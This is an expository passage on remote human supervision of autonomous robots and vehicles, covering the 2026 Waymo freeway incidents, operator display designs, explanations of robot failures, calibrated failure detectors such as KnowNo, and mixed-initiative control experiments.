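On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone.

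California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 17 November, the DMV said the restriction would stay until Waymo showed that it had fixed the problem.

None of the news reports on these incidents establishes whether the cars requested help or remote staff advised them. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a weak source, reports that the police did not communicate with Waymo about the incident on Interstate 280. Even if this is true, the car could have contacted Waymo's staff without the police knowing.

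Quite possibly, no human was involved. Waymo's agents respond to requests and don't monitor the cars, so a car that fails to recognise a construction zone may not alert them. Freedom Bunker also quotes Waymo's June recall filing, which followed similar incidents in the spring. According to the filing, the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, too, the software could assign high confidence to its choice and never send a request. Having more agents on duty would not help with problems that are never reported to them.

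A request might also come too late. A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) covers about 290 m in ten seconds, so it would have to slow down before it could usefully wait for an answer, and slowing sharply on a freeway is itself dangerous.

The incidents also weaken the argument that engineers can correct a whole fleet at once. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, but by November its cars were entering construction zones again. A software update can reach every car quickly, but if it doesn't solve the problem, every car still has the same weakness, which may be why three cars drove into the same closure.

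Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles on their own. Adding remote agents would not meet that condition. Meanwhile, Waymo continues its freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. They can brake without waiting for the car to request help, but they have to stay alert through long stretches when the car drives well.

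## What the operator needs to see

The agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin was in Michigan and relied on a screen. All remote operators depend on a display, and a poor one can easily lead a competent person to make a bad decision. Designers differ on what the display should show. Some want it to explain the robot's behaviour, some want it to show the physical limits the robot works within, and others want it to show very little until something changes.

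### Three ways to design the display

Agent transparency is how far an interface lets the operator see what the robot is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The usual model comes from a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), and has three levels. Level 1 shows the robot's current goal and action, level 2 shows its reasoning, and level 3 shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. The levels support, in order, Endsley's three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting). However, all three show the software's own view of the situation, which may be wrong.

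*Ecological interface design*, which the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for industrial plants, tries to avoid this dependence. They were especially concerned with events that are unfamiliar to operators and that designers did not foresee. Nobody can write a procedure or an explanation for such an event in advance, but the laws of physics and the machine's purpose still apply, so the display shows those constraints. For a water tank, it might plot the inflow, outflow and level together. If more water flows in than out and the level still falls, the operator can infer a leak, even if the tank has no leak alarm.

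An ecological display also connects the machine's purpose to its parts. The operator can trace the goal of getting the robot home down to the energy this takes, then to the battery and motors that supply and use it. Tracing the same links upward shows why a weak battery matters.

People who worry about operators watching several machines suggest showing very little. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, sketches a display for a control centre on shore, where one person might supervise up to six crewless ships. A window opens only when a ship's software raises an alarm. It summarises the situation, shows the software's planned action and lists alternatives. A timer counts down to when the software will act if nobody responds. Porathe reserves the window for decisions that allow between one and ten minutes, and leaves split-second ones to the software. The ship always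 has a plan and may already be carrying it out, so control never passes to an operator who isn't ready.

Porathe points out that the main weakness of this design is that no window opens if the software misses a problem, and if it misdiagnoses the problem, the window shows the wrong information and wastes the operator's time. The design was also purely a desk exercise, because the pandemic kept Porathe from consulting users.

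### One stuck robot on three screens

Suppose a loose rope has wound into the tunnel robot's left track. The software has no category for ropes. It detects that the robot isn't moving as commanded, so it classifies the floor ahead as impassable. The table below shows what the three designs might display, with invented numbers. An ecological display would mostly use graphics, but the table describes its content in words.

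| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Goal: explore left branch. Now: replanning. Reason: floor classed as impassable after 10 s without movement. Next: back up 0.5 m and pass on the right. Expected time: 25 s. Chance of success: 70%. |
| Ecological | Left track: 240 W, 0 m/s. Right track: 60 W, 0.1 m/s. Slope: 3° (limit 30°). Clearance: 0.4 m each side. Battery: 41% (22% needed to return). |
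| Alarm only | Nothing for the first 10 s. Then: Path blocked. Backing up to try another route in 20 s. Options: continue, stop, place waypoint. |

The transparency display shows the operator that the robot has a plan and needs 25 seconds to try it, which is a good reason to save the only waypoint for now. The stated reason is also useful because it shows that the software only inferred an obstacle from the lack of movement and hasn't detected one. If the camera shows a flat, clear floor, the operator can doubt the diagnosis. The operator should then doubt the 70% too, since the software calculated it based on that diagnosis.

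The ecological display lets the operator rule out several causes at once. The slope is gentle and there is plenty of room, so the terrain probably isn't stopping the robot. The left motor is drawing four times as much power as the right without turning its track, so something is holding the track. The operator can work this out even if nobody at the company anticipated a rope. But the display doesn't show that the robot is about to back up, which might free the rope or wind it tighter. The operator also has to know that 240 W is a lot of power for a flat floor.

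The alarm window is the quickest to read, and it clearly shows what will happen if the operator does nothing. But it describes the problem as a blocked path, and an operator who accepts that description might use the waypoint for a detour that the robot can't drive.

The most useful display depends on the fault. If the planner had only paused to recalculate, the transparency display would help most, because it would show that the robot should move again in a few seconds. The ecological display would show a healthy robot standing still for no visible reason. The alarm display is the least demanding for someone watching six robots that are all working well. An interface could combine the three, for example in an alarm window that first shows a short explanation, with the physical measurements one click away.

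### Explanations for novices

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested what an explanation should contain if the person helping the robot has no technical training. In the simulation, a household robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, including that the object was missing, hidden from view or too far away.

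They recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes before receiving any explanations, assuming these people weren't novices. They divided the remaining 70 into five groups of 13 to 15. One group never received an explanation. Another was told only which action had failed, for instance that the robot could not find the object. A third was also told the *context*, in this case that the object was hidden from view. A fourth was told the failed action and the *history*, in this case that the robot had finished scanning its surroundings before it failed. The last group received all three.

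All participants first watched three successful runs, then six failures without explanations. They then saw twelve more failures, two for each cause, with whatever explanation their group was assigned. Each time they saw short animations and three views of the robot's final position, and had to identify the cause and suggest a solution. Das and colleagues measured how much each person's F1 score improved between the two rounds of failures. This score is

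$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of a person's answers naming a given cause that were correct, and $R$ is the share of that cause's actual occurrences that the person recognised. Someone who blames a hidden object every time gets a perfect $R$ for hidden objects but a poor $P$.

The table gives the p-values for the main comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

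| Comparison | Identifying the cause | Choosing the remedy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Context against no explanation | 0.0012 | 0.007 |
| Context against failed action without context | 0.014 | not significant |
| History against no explanation | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| All three parts against no explanation, internal faults | 0.0018 | 0.044 |
| All three parts against no explanation, external faults | 0.027 | not significant |

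Internal faults are failures of the robot's hardware or software, which a camera picture usually doesn't reveal. External faults, such as a missing object, are visible in the scene. Explanations with all three parts helped people identify both kinds, but they are especially valuable for internal faults because people have little other information about them.

The evidence on choosing a remedy is weaker than the table suggests. Das and colleagues tested whether the groups differed at all before comparing pairs of groups. They found no significant overall difference for remedies, whether they grouped people by context or by history, or looked at internal and external faults separately. A novice who knows that an arm can't reach a cup may still not know whether to move the cup, the robot or something else.

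The benefit of history is also uncertain. The significant difference is between people who received history, half of whom also received context, and people who received no explanation. This doesn't establish that adding history improves an explanation that already includes context.

A larger limitation is that the context often contained the answer. A participant who reads that the object is hidden from view only has to understand and believe that sentence, without diagnosing anything. The sentence is still useful, since people without it did worse. But this approach works only when the software can identify the cause, and Das and colleagues left unknown errors to later work. In the rope example, the software could not have given a correct explanation.

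### Explanations written by software

Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write the explanations, using 60 simulated runs in the kitchen, and tested it on 12 runs in an office with different objects. On average across ten versions of the network, about 82% of its explanations of failures were correct. It sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects, and sometimes wrongly gave an object's position as the cause of a fault in the robot's navigation.

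In a second study, 41 people (out of 45 recruited) received no explanation, a scripted one or one generated by the best version of the network. The generated explanations helped people identify causes (p = 0.0005), with no significant difference between generated and scripted explanations. For choosing remedies, scripted explanations were significantly better than none (p = 0.038), while generated ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). With only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate difference between scripted and generated explanations.

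The researchers also chose the version that performed best on the same 12 office runs that the participants later saw. This probably made the explanations more accurate than they would be in a new building.

If about one explanation in five is wrong, operators need a way to recognise the wrong ones. An explanation that a cup is out of reach can be equally fluent whether or not it is true. Operators could check it more easily if the display also showed the evidence, such as the measured distance to the cup and the length of the robot's arm.

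Neither study included experts, so they don't show whether an interface should adjust its detail to the operator's skill. Someone who knows how the robot plans its movements might need only the name of the failed action, or might want data that would confuse a novice.

### Transparency for trained operators

Experiments with other machines generally favour transparency. Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarise simulation experiments with a robot member of an infantry squad and a system for directing several unmanned vehicles. They report that people consistently performed better with more transparent machines and considered them more trustworthy. The researchers developed the transparency model themselves, so independent tests are important.

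In one such test, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system that keeps ships from colliding or running aground. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this kind of task affected situation awareness and performance but not mental workload. It recommends making autonomous systems' reasoning visible to operators.

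The dissertation also includes a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) of earlier experiments. Reviews of this research suggest that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions or making the work feel harder.

The results vary. In one experiment for the US Army, neither situation awareness nor workload differed significantly between three displays with different amounts of information. Trust rose in only one group, which was not the group shown the most information.

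A useful display should raise an operator's trust when the robot is right and lower it when the robot is wrong, so more trust isn't necessarily good. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of a robot's good plans and 30% of its bad ones. If a new display raises these figures to 95% and 60%, the operator accepts more good plans but also twice as many bad ones. That may be worthwhile if bad plans are rare and harmless, but probably not if one of them could destroy the robot. Studies of transparency should therefore separately report how people respond to correct and incorrect advice, because an average can hide over-reliance.

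The navigators were also already looking at the display when their task began, so the task doesn't test whether an explanation helps an operator notice trouble after three uneventful hours.

### A record of the safety filter's actions

Hobbs and colleagues based the STARS satellite interface partly on the three levels of transparency. The interface shows the operator several courses of action and the path the satellite would probably follow in each. The operator can choose one or use their own plan instead.

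The STARS timeline marks each moment when the safety filter changed a command and gives the reason. In the published mock-up, the filter acted to keep the satellite a minimum distance from another spacecraft. Without such a record, the operator may see an unexpected turn and not know whether it came from the neural network or the safety filter.

The operator could also learn from the pattern of marks. One intervention during a close approach is probably routine, but ten in a row for the same rule may mean that the network is in a situation its training didn't cover, which would be a good reason to switch to another network or a scripted command. The timeline would be more useful if it also showed the size of each change, since cutting the thrust by 1% is very different from reversing it.

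Hobbs and colleagues left to later work the testing of the timeline, and the rest of the interface, with operators. Such tests could check, for example, whether operators learn to ignore the timeline when harmless marks are frequent.

An empty timeline is also weak evidence that the satellite is safe. If the satellite's estimate of its distance is wrong, the filter may not act and the timeline may stay empty until the collision.

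### What operators struggle to see

Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 14 of whom worked in robotics research or engineering. Even so, many described situations in which they had misread what a robot was doing. In an aircraft factory, someone thought a robot was broken when it was planning its next movement. Someone else kept trying to send a robot through a narrow doorway without realising that it had caught on the frame. Both robots stood still, but the first needed to be left alone and the second needed to be freed.

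Several problems came from the robot's surroundings. Operators forced a slow robot up a rocky slope because the screen didn't make clear how difficult the ground was. The robot rolled over and broke the drone it was carrying. Another operator remembered a door as open and sent a robot back to it, although the current laser data showed that it was now closed. It would help if the map distinguished places the robot can see now from places it last saw ten minutes ago.

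Other confusions came from the software. One operator couldn't understand why a fruit-picking arm took a strange path to an apple. The accurate explanation is that its planner found eight acceptable paths and picked one at random. Because there was no reason to prefer that path over the others, giving one would have been misleading.

Nine of the 16 wanted to ask the robot for explanations, such as why it was doing one thing and not another. One wanted to know how uncertain the robot was, because a robot that predicts it will fail needs help more than one that is only slow. Four suggested comparing their own prediction with the robot's before sending a command. In the tunnel, the interface could show the path the robot would take to a proposed waypoint, so the operator notices a bad placement before using up the only waypoint.

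Astronauts can face even less helpful messages. *Cosmic Trouble Shooting*, a master's thesis written with the German Aerospace Center (Filthaut, 2023), studied how astronauts on the International Space Station control a humanoid robot on Earth to prepare for work on Mars. When the robot can't find a way to carry out a request, it stands still for several seconds and may then display "Error Message: None". The astronaut can't tell from this whether the object is out of reach, something is in the way or the robot has failed to recognise the object.

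Filthaut designed a view of the robot from outside, as in many video games, and a page that guides the astronaut through possible reasons a plan failed. She reports that both improved the user experience and reduced mental workload compared with the existing interface. The outside view could especially help astronauts judge reach and obstacles, which are hard to see from the robot's own cameras. However, a lower workload doesn't necessarily mean that people find the right cause more often.

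### Comparing what happened with what could have happened

Spacecraft operators often look for anomalies by comparing the data they receive with a prediction. This is fairly simple if the spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands, but an autonomous spacecraft may respond to events that nobody on Earth knew about, so thousands of outcomes may be acceptable. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) designed tools for this problem at JPL, using an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton.

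Before the spacecraft receives its goals, the software simulates the plan thousands of times, varying such things as how long activities take and whether a camera fails, and groups similar outcomes. When the real data arrive, the operator finds the group that matches best and looks at the differences. The display can list both unpredicted events and predicted events that never happened. Listing the missing events is important because people easily overlook a message that should have arrived but didn't.

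Castano and colleagues tried mock-ups of the tools in a three-day exercise with six people, two of whom were from their own project. The group planned observations of plumes, which are jets of material rising from Triton's surface. The researchers added an unexpected camera reset to see how the participants would react. Participants generally completed their tasks and found the comparison useful, especially when some data were missing. But a facilitator had to click through the screens for them, so the exercise was better at showing what information people wanted than at measuring how quickly or accurately they could work.

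The software's early, rough predictions also omitted the 2% chance of completing all three desired observations, which a scientist wanted to see sooner. The scientist said that, without knowing this, a team could have spent a month arguing about which observation to give up. Even an unlikely outcome can be worth displaying if it changes what people are trying to decide.

### When more information becomes too much

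An interface can show unnecessary information and still lack information the operator needs. Eight of the people whom Senaratne and colleagues interviewed complained of unnecessary information, such as crowded screens or the same item in several places, and said it made the robot harder to understand. This gives some support to the common objection that all this information would overwhelm the operator, but nine interviewees complained of missing information.

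None of them gave an example of harm from knowing too much about a mission, although they agreed that following every detail of every robot was neither necessary nor realistic. The main difficulty seems to be finding the important facts among the rest. In the exercise at JPL, the autonomy engineer did almost all the analysis with a timeline, a graph of resources and short warning messages, and made little use of a detailed diagram of how the tasks depended on each other. The engineer belonged to the project team, so unfamiliarity with the diagram probably doesn't explain this. Castano and colleagues think the diagram may still be needed for more complicated plans.

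An explanation can also save more time than it costs. In the earlier fan-out example, each robot worked alone for nine minutes and then needed one minute of help, so one person could serve 10 robots. If an explanation takes 5 seconds to read but saves 20 seconds of searching through camera pictures, the interaction time falls to 45 seconds and the fan-out rises to

$$F = \frac{540}{45} + 1 = 13.$$

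If it takes the same 5 seconds to read and saves no time, the fan-out drops to about 9. Designers should therefore measure the time from the first look at the screen to the finished response, as well as how busy the screen appears.

The objection is strongest when time is short. Some of the interviewed operators warned that a long discussion with the robot could itself cause the mission to fail. Das and colleagues allowed their explanations to be any length and didn't test the trade-off between detail and brevity. A reasonable approach is to first show one line with the problem, the planned response and the time left, and provide the evidence on request.

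If information is available only on request, operators may miss it because they don't know they should ask. The person who remembered an open door had no reason to request the latest laser scan. Some facts should therefore appear without a request, especially those that contradict what the operator probably believes.

### When the display relies on a faulty sensor

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked all three speed-measuring tubes on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The automatic flight system lost its speed readings and handed control to the pilots, who couldn't make sense of their displays. All 228 people on board died. Porathe uses the accident to argue for a display that quickly brings people up to date. But that display would also depend on working sensors, and three sensors of the same kind can fail together.

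The tunnel robot could have a smaller version of this problem. Suppose there is no rope and the left track turns normally, but its speed sensor has failed and reads zero. The software diagnoses a jammed track. The transparency display clearly states this wrong reason for stopping, and the alarm window offers ways to free a track that is not jammed.

The ecological display may do better because it shows measurements that should agree. If the speed sensor shows the left track stopped, but the track's motor is using an ordinary 60 W and the laser map shows the robot driving straight ahead, the operator can conclude that the sensor is probably wrong. This only works if the measurements are independent. On Hitomi, a display of the calculated Sun angle beside the estimated orientation would have looked reassuring, because the angle was calculated from that estimate.

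Software can look for such contradictions too. Castano and colleagues describe a program that treats a reading as possibly faulty and works out which explanation fits all the data best. In a simplified version, a sensor measures a magnetic field once a second. Let $z_k$ be the reading at second $k$ and $x_k$ the true field, which the program has to estimate. The field normally changes by about $s$ from one second to the next, and the sensor's usual error is about $r$. The program chooses the values of $x_k$ that make the total mismatch $E$ as small as possible:

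$$E = \sum_k \frac{(x_{k+1}-x_k)^2}{s^2} + \sum_k \frac{(z_k-x_k)^2}{r^2}.$$

The first sum grows when the estimated field jumps, and the second grows when it departs from the readings. Suppose three readings are 50, 80 and 50 nanotesla, with $s = 2$ and $r = 1$. If the program keeps all three, the smallest possible $E$ is about 257. If it discards the 80, a steady field of 50 fits the other two exactly, and $E$ falls to zero. The program has to add some penalty for each discarded reading, or it would discard them all, but any reasonable penalty would be far below 257. It therefore marks the reading of 80 as probably a fault.

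The same method can help interpret a missing detection. If the spacecraft reports no plume on Triton, there may be no plume, or the detector's threshold may be too high. The program compares the two explanations using repeated observations and information about the detector's usual errors. Castano and colleagues planned to add these results to the operators' display, but the exercise with six people didn't test them.

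The program depends on its model of how the field behaves. A real field can change abruptly, and the hypothetical Neptune mission was meant to look for such changes. If the model were too smooth, the program would mistake a discovery for a sensor fault. Hitomi's software made a similar error when it rejected the star tracker's readings.

The display should show which readings the software has rejected and why. A line such as "star tracker rejected: differs from estimate by more than 1°" would have given the Hitomi satellite's ground staff a much better clue than the estimated orientation alone, provided they had time to read it and knew that the estimate could be wrong.

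The display should also show whether a value comes from a sensor or a calculation, and how old it is. Porathe suggests that when a control centre loses contact with a ship, a copy of the ship's software on shore could keep simulating its movements. This would help the operator follow events through a short interruption. But the simulated ship will stay on course even if the real one has hit something, so an operator who doesn't know the picture is simulated could easily assume that all is well.

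## Whether the robot or the operator should call for intervention

Even a good display helps only when someone is looking at it, so someone or something has to determine when the operator should step in. This can be the operator, as in Robinson and colleagues' search missions, or the robot's software, as in most robotaxis. In a third arrangement, either can start the intervention.

### Who starts the intervention

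An operator who watches the robot and decides when to intervene can respond to problems that the software doesn't detect. For example, the operator may see on camera that a passage is flooded and stop the robot before anything goes wrong. The typical failure is that the operator misses an event, because attention fades when little is happening on the display.

If the robot is responsible for requesting help, the operator can do other work until it does, and one person can supervise many robots. The typical failure is that the software is wrong but confident, so it sends no request. This may be what happened when Waymo's cars drove into a closed section of freeway. The operator may even take the lack of a request as a sign that all is well.

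*Mixed initiative* lets the operator and the software each take over from the other, for example when the operator is distracted or the software makes a mistake with high confidence. If each misses one problem in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in a hundred. In practice their mistakes are probably related, because an operator who expects an alarm is likely to watch less closely. Mixed initiative also creates a new problem because the operator and the software can take control away from each other.

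### How software can detect that a robot needs help

The simplest method is a progress check. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, built one for a wheeled robot. A route planner with an idealised map calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The software compares this with the robot's actual speed and smooths the difference, so that a brief pause doesn't count as a problem:

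$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest shortfall in speed and $E_t$ is the smoothed shortfall. The researchers chose the weight of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 m/s to match the moments when people in an earlier experiment switched control. The largest shortfall the software can register is 0.1 m/s, so if a robot that was on schedule suddenly stops, $E_t$ passes the threshold after 20 readings.

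A progress check doesn't need to identify the cause of a problem, so it works for a jammed track as well as a planning error. However, it won't detect the error when a robot drives quickly to the wrong place.

A second method compares sensor readings with predicted ones. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained software on successful demonstrations of surgical tasks to predict how the camera picture normally changes in response to the robot's commands. The software raises an alarm if the real picture differs too much from the prediction. This requires no examples of failure. But if the scene was already abnormal, the prediction starts from an abnormal picture, and the alarm may not go off.

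Software can also compare the commands of several separately trained copies of the robot's controller and treat large differences as a sign of trouble. Huang and colleagues tested such a detector with three copies. It caught 19 of 20 runs in which the robot dropped a needle, but none of the 20 in which the needle slipped. Copies that learned from the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake.

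The last method uses the model's own confidence. A learned model can usually give a confidence score with each answer, but a score of 90% doesn't mean the model is right nine times out of ten. Engineers therefore *calibrate* the score by comparing it with known results and setting the threshold for requesting help accordingly.

### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a calibrated method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence, and KnowNo discards those below a threshold. If only one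 option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a human to choose.

KnowNo sets the threshold by *conformal prediction*. The researchers first collect $N$ example scenarios and mark the correct option in each. For scenario $i$, they calculate

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i},$$

where $x_i$ describes the scenario, $y_i$ is the correct option and $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's confidence in it. The score $\kappa_i$ is high when the model had little confidence in the correct answer. If the user accepts a failure rate of $\epsilon$, the researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

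$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. They call this score $\hat q$. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$.

With 19 examples and an accepted failure rate of 20%, $\hat q$ is the 16th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, KnowNo keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. A robot with a confidence of 0.5 in the plastic bowl and 0.4 in the metal one would keep both options and ask for help. With confidences of 0.85 and 0.1, it would keep only the plastic bowl and go ahead.

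This works because, if the new scenario and the 19 examples all come independently from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 16 is 16 in 20, or 80%, in which case KnowNo keeps the correct option. This reasoning holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a worse model has to ask more often. In one comparison, KnowNo reached its target by asking in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

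Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter calculation that allows for an unlucky choice of examples. They tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. The robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% without human help. But it completed the task in only 76%, presumably because it couldn't always carry out a good plan.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, KnowNo raised the completion rate from 38% to 74%, but the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

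### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's guarantee covers the finished task only if the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects and the robot can carry out the chosen step. The human must also answer correctly, which the agent in the Austin school-bus incident did not do. New scenarios must come from the same source as the examples.

A novel situation breaks this last assumption, that the new score is equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Suppose the robot finds a plastic bowl with a thin metal rim, and no example contained anything similar. The model may give "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" a confidence of 0.95, which leaves only that option, so the robot goes ahead without asking. Because the assumption fails, the calibration doesn't limit how often such mistakes happen.

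Even when nothing is novel, the guarantee covers only the robot's average success rate across scenarios. If one scenario in ten involves a hazard, a robot that fails in all of those and succeeds in all the others has a success rate of 90%, which meets a target of 85%.

### Recent detectors for learned robots

KnowNo checks a plan before the robot carries it out, while most newer detectors monitor the robot as it moves. Huang and colleagues tested their detector on four surgery-like tasks, two in simulation and two with a real robot and artificial tissue. Using a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector raised an alarm in 95.6% of 320 failed runs and 2.5% of 80 successful ones.

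The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by making the gripper open. The detector caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 natural failures. The lower figure is probably the better guide to real use.

The alarms also came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began, so the detector gave no advance warning. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the picture, but 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unusual place. Stopping after a second may be good enough if the robot has dropped a needle, but not if it is cutting in the wrong place.

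Camera position made a large difference, as did the rule for combining two cameras:

| Alarm rule | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrist camera only | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Fixed camera only | 46.2% | 0% |
| Either camera | 96.2% | 2.5% |
| Both cameras | 45.6% | 0% |

Requiring both cameras to agree removes the false alarms but misses more than half of the failures. Detectors that combine different kinds of check involve the same choice. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when checks on the robot's observations and its actions both indicate trouble. The one in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm when either of its two checks does. Requiring both checks makes sense when interruptions are very disruptive, while accepting either one makes sense when a missed failure could injure someone.

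Some detectors aim to give a warning before the failure. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained detectors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. They trained the detectors on three simulated tasks and tested them on seven others. They measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. Their best detectors reached about 82% and 83% for two of the models, but only 56% for a third, OpenVLA. Robots controlled by OpenVLA often froze, which a simple progress check might have caught.

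At its most accurate setting, the *FailureSpot* detector raised alarms before failures began on average, though some individual alarms may have come after their failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that an early average can also be misleading, because a detector that immediately raises an alarm in every run has a very early average but is useless.

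### Guarantees on unfamiliar tasks

Most detectors with a statistical guarantee limit only false alarms. Engineers can set such a limit using only successful runs, but they can't tell from it how many failures the detector will miss. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues set their detector's threshold to limit both false alarms and failures that it doesn't flag in time.

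Both limits held in every run for which the method certified a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the limit on false alarms held in only 40 to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0 to 21% for rival methods. This is a large improvement, but the limit still failed in at least one in seven certified runs, which makes it a weak guarantee.

One remedy is to calibrate on more varied runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train a detector and set its threshold. They tested the detector on a real robot arm under conditions such as clutter, different lighting and new objects. The average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one robot model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another.

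These gains are less impressive beside the simplest baseline, which declared every run a failure. It had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.77, beating the improved detector on the first model. Constant alarms can get a good F1 score when most runs fail, but they would be useless on a robot that usually succeeds.

### What an alarm means when failures are rare

Four out of five of Huang and colleagues' test runs were failures. Failures of a working robot are much rarer, and this changes how much an alarm means. Suppose that one minute in 200 contains a failure, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm in 2% of normal minutes. The chance that an alarm is real is

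$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.95}{0.005 \times 0.95 + 0.995 \times 0.02} \approx 19\%.$$

Two hundred hours of operation would include 60 minutes with a failure. The detector would catch 57 of them and raise about 239 false alarms. An operator supervising ten such robots would get an alarm roughly every four minutes, and four out of five would be false.

An operator could easily start to treat these alarms as noise, like the pilots who turned off warning systems after frequent false alarms. Ignoring an alarm would be right four times out of five, so experience would seem to support the habit. But the chance of a failure is 19% after an alarm, compared with 0.5% before it. Checking is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about five times as great as the burden of checking.

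If the detector raises no alarm for a minute, there is only about a 1 in 3,900 chance that a failure occurred in that minute. That can reasonably reassure an operator, provided the detector works as well as it did in testing. It may not in a novel situation, so the operator still needs to look at the robot occasionally.

Catching more failures would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught every failure, the share would be only 20%. Cutting false alarms from 2% of normal minutes to 0.2% would raise it to 70%. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a bound on this share as well as the error rates, which is helpful because an operator needs to know how likely an alarm is to be real when it goes off.

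A second check can also filter the alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, 68% of the remaining alarms are real, but the two checks together catch only about 51 of the 60 failures. Both figures assume that the two checks' mistakes are unrelated.

The false-alarm rate must also cover the same period as the failure rate. Huang and colleagues' 2.5% false-alarm rate is per successful run, so it can't replace the 2% per minute in this example. A detector with a 2% chance of a false alarm in each normal minute would have about a 70% chance of at least one in an hour of normal operation.

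### When either side can take control

Chiou and colleagues tested mixed initiative in two experiments. Either the robot drove itself to a destination or the operator drove it with a joypad. In the mixed mode, the operator could switch between the two at any time, and so could the software, based on its progress check.

Sixteen people did the first experiment in simulation. They had to take the robot through a maze-like arena and back as quickly and safely as they could. In one area, the researchers added noise to the laser scanner to make the robot drive worse. In another, they distracted the operator with puzzles about rotated shapes. The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people had to search offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented victims, and mark what they found on a paper floor plan.

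| Who could switch control | Average time, simulation | Average time, real robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody (joypad only) | not compared | 366 s |
| Operator | 419 s | 328 s |
| Software | 392 s | not tested |
| Either | 374 s | 350 s |

In the simulation, people were fastest when either the operator or the software could switch, and they found this less demanding than doing all the switching themselves. But the operator-only times came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The comparison between the other two modes is fairer, because the researchers varied their order. In the mixed mode, the software made only one or two of the roughly 14 switches per run, and the operators made the rest.

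The second experiment avoided the practice problem by testing all three modes together in varying order. Operators were significantly faster when they could switch control themselves than when they could only use the joypad. The mixed mode wasn't significantly different from either, but with only 12 people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

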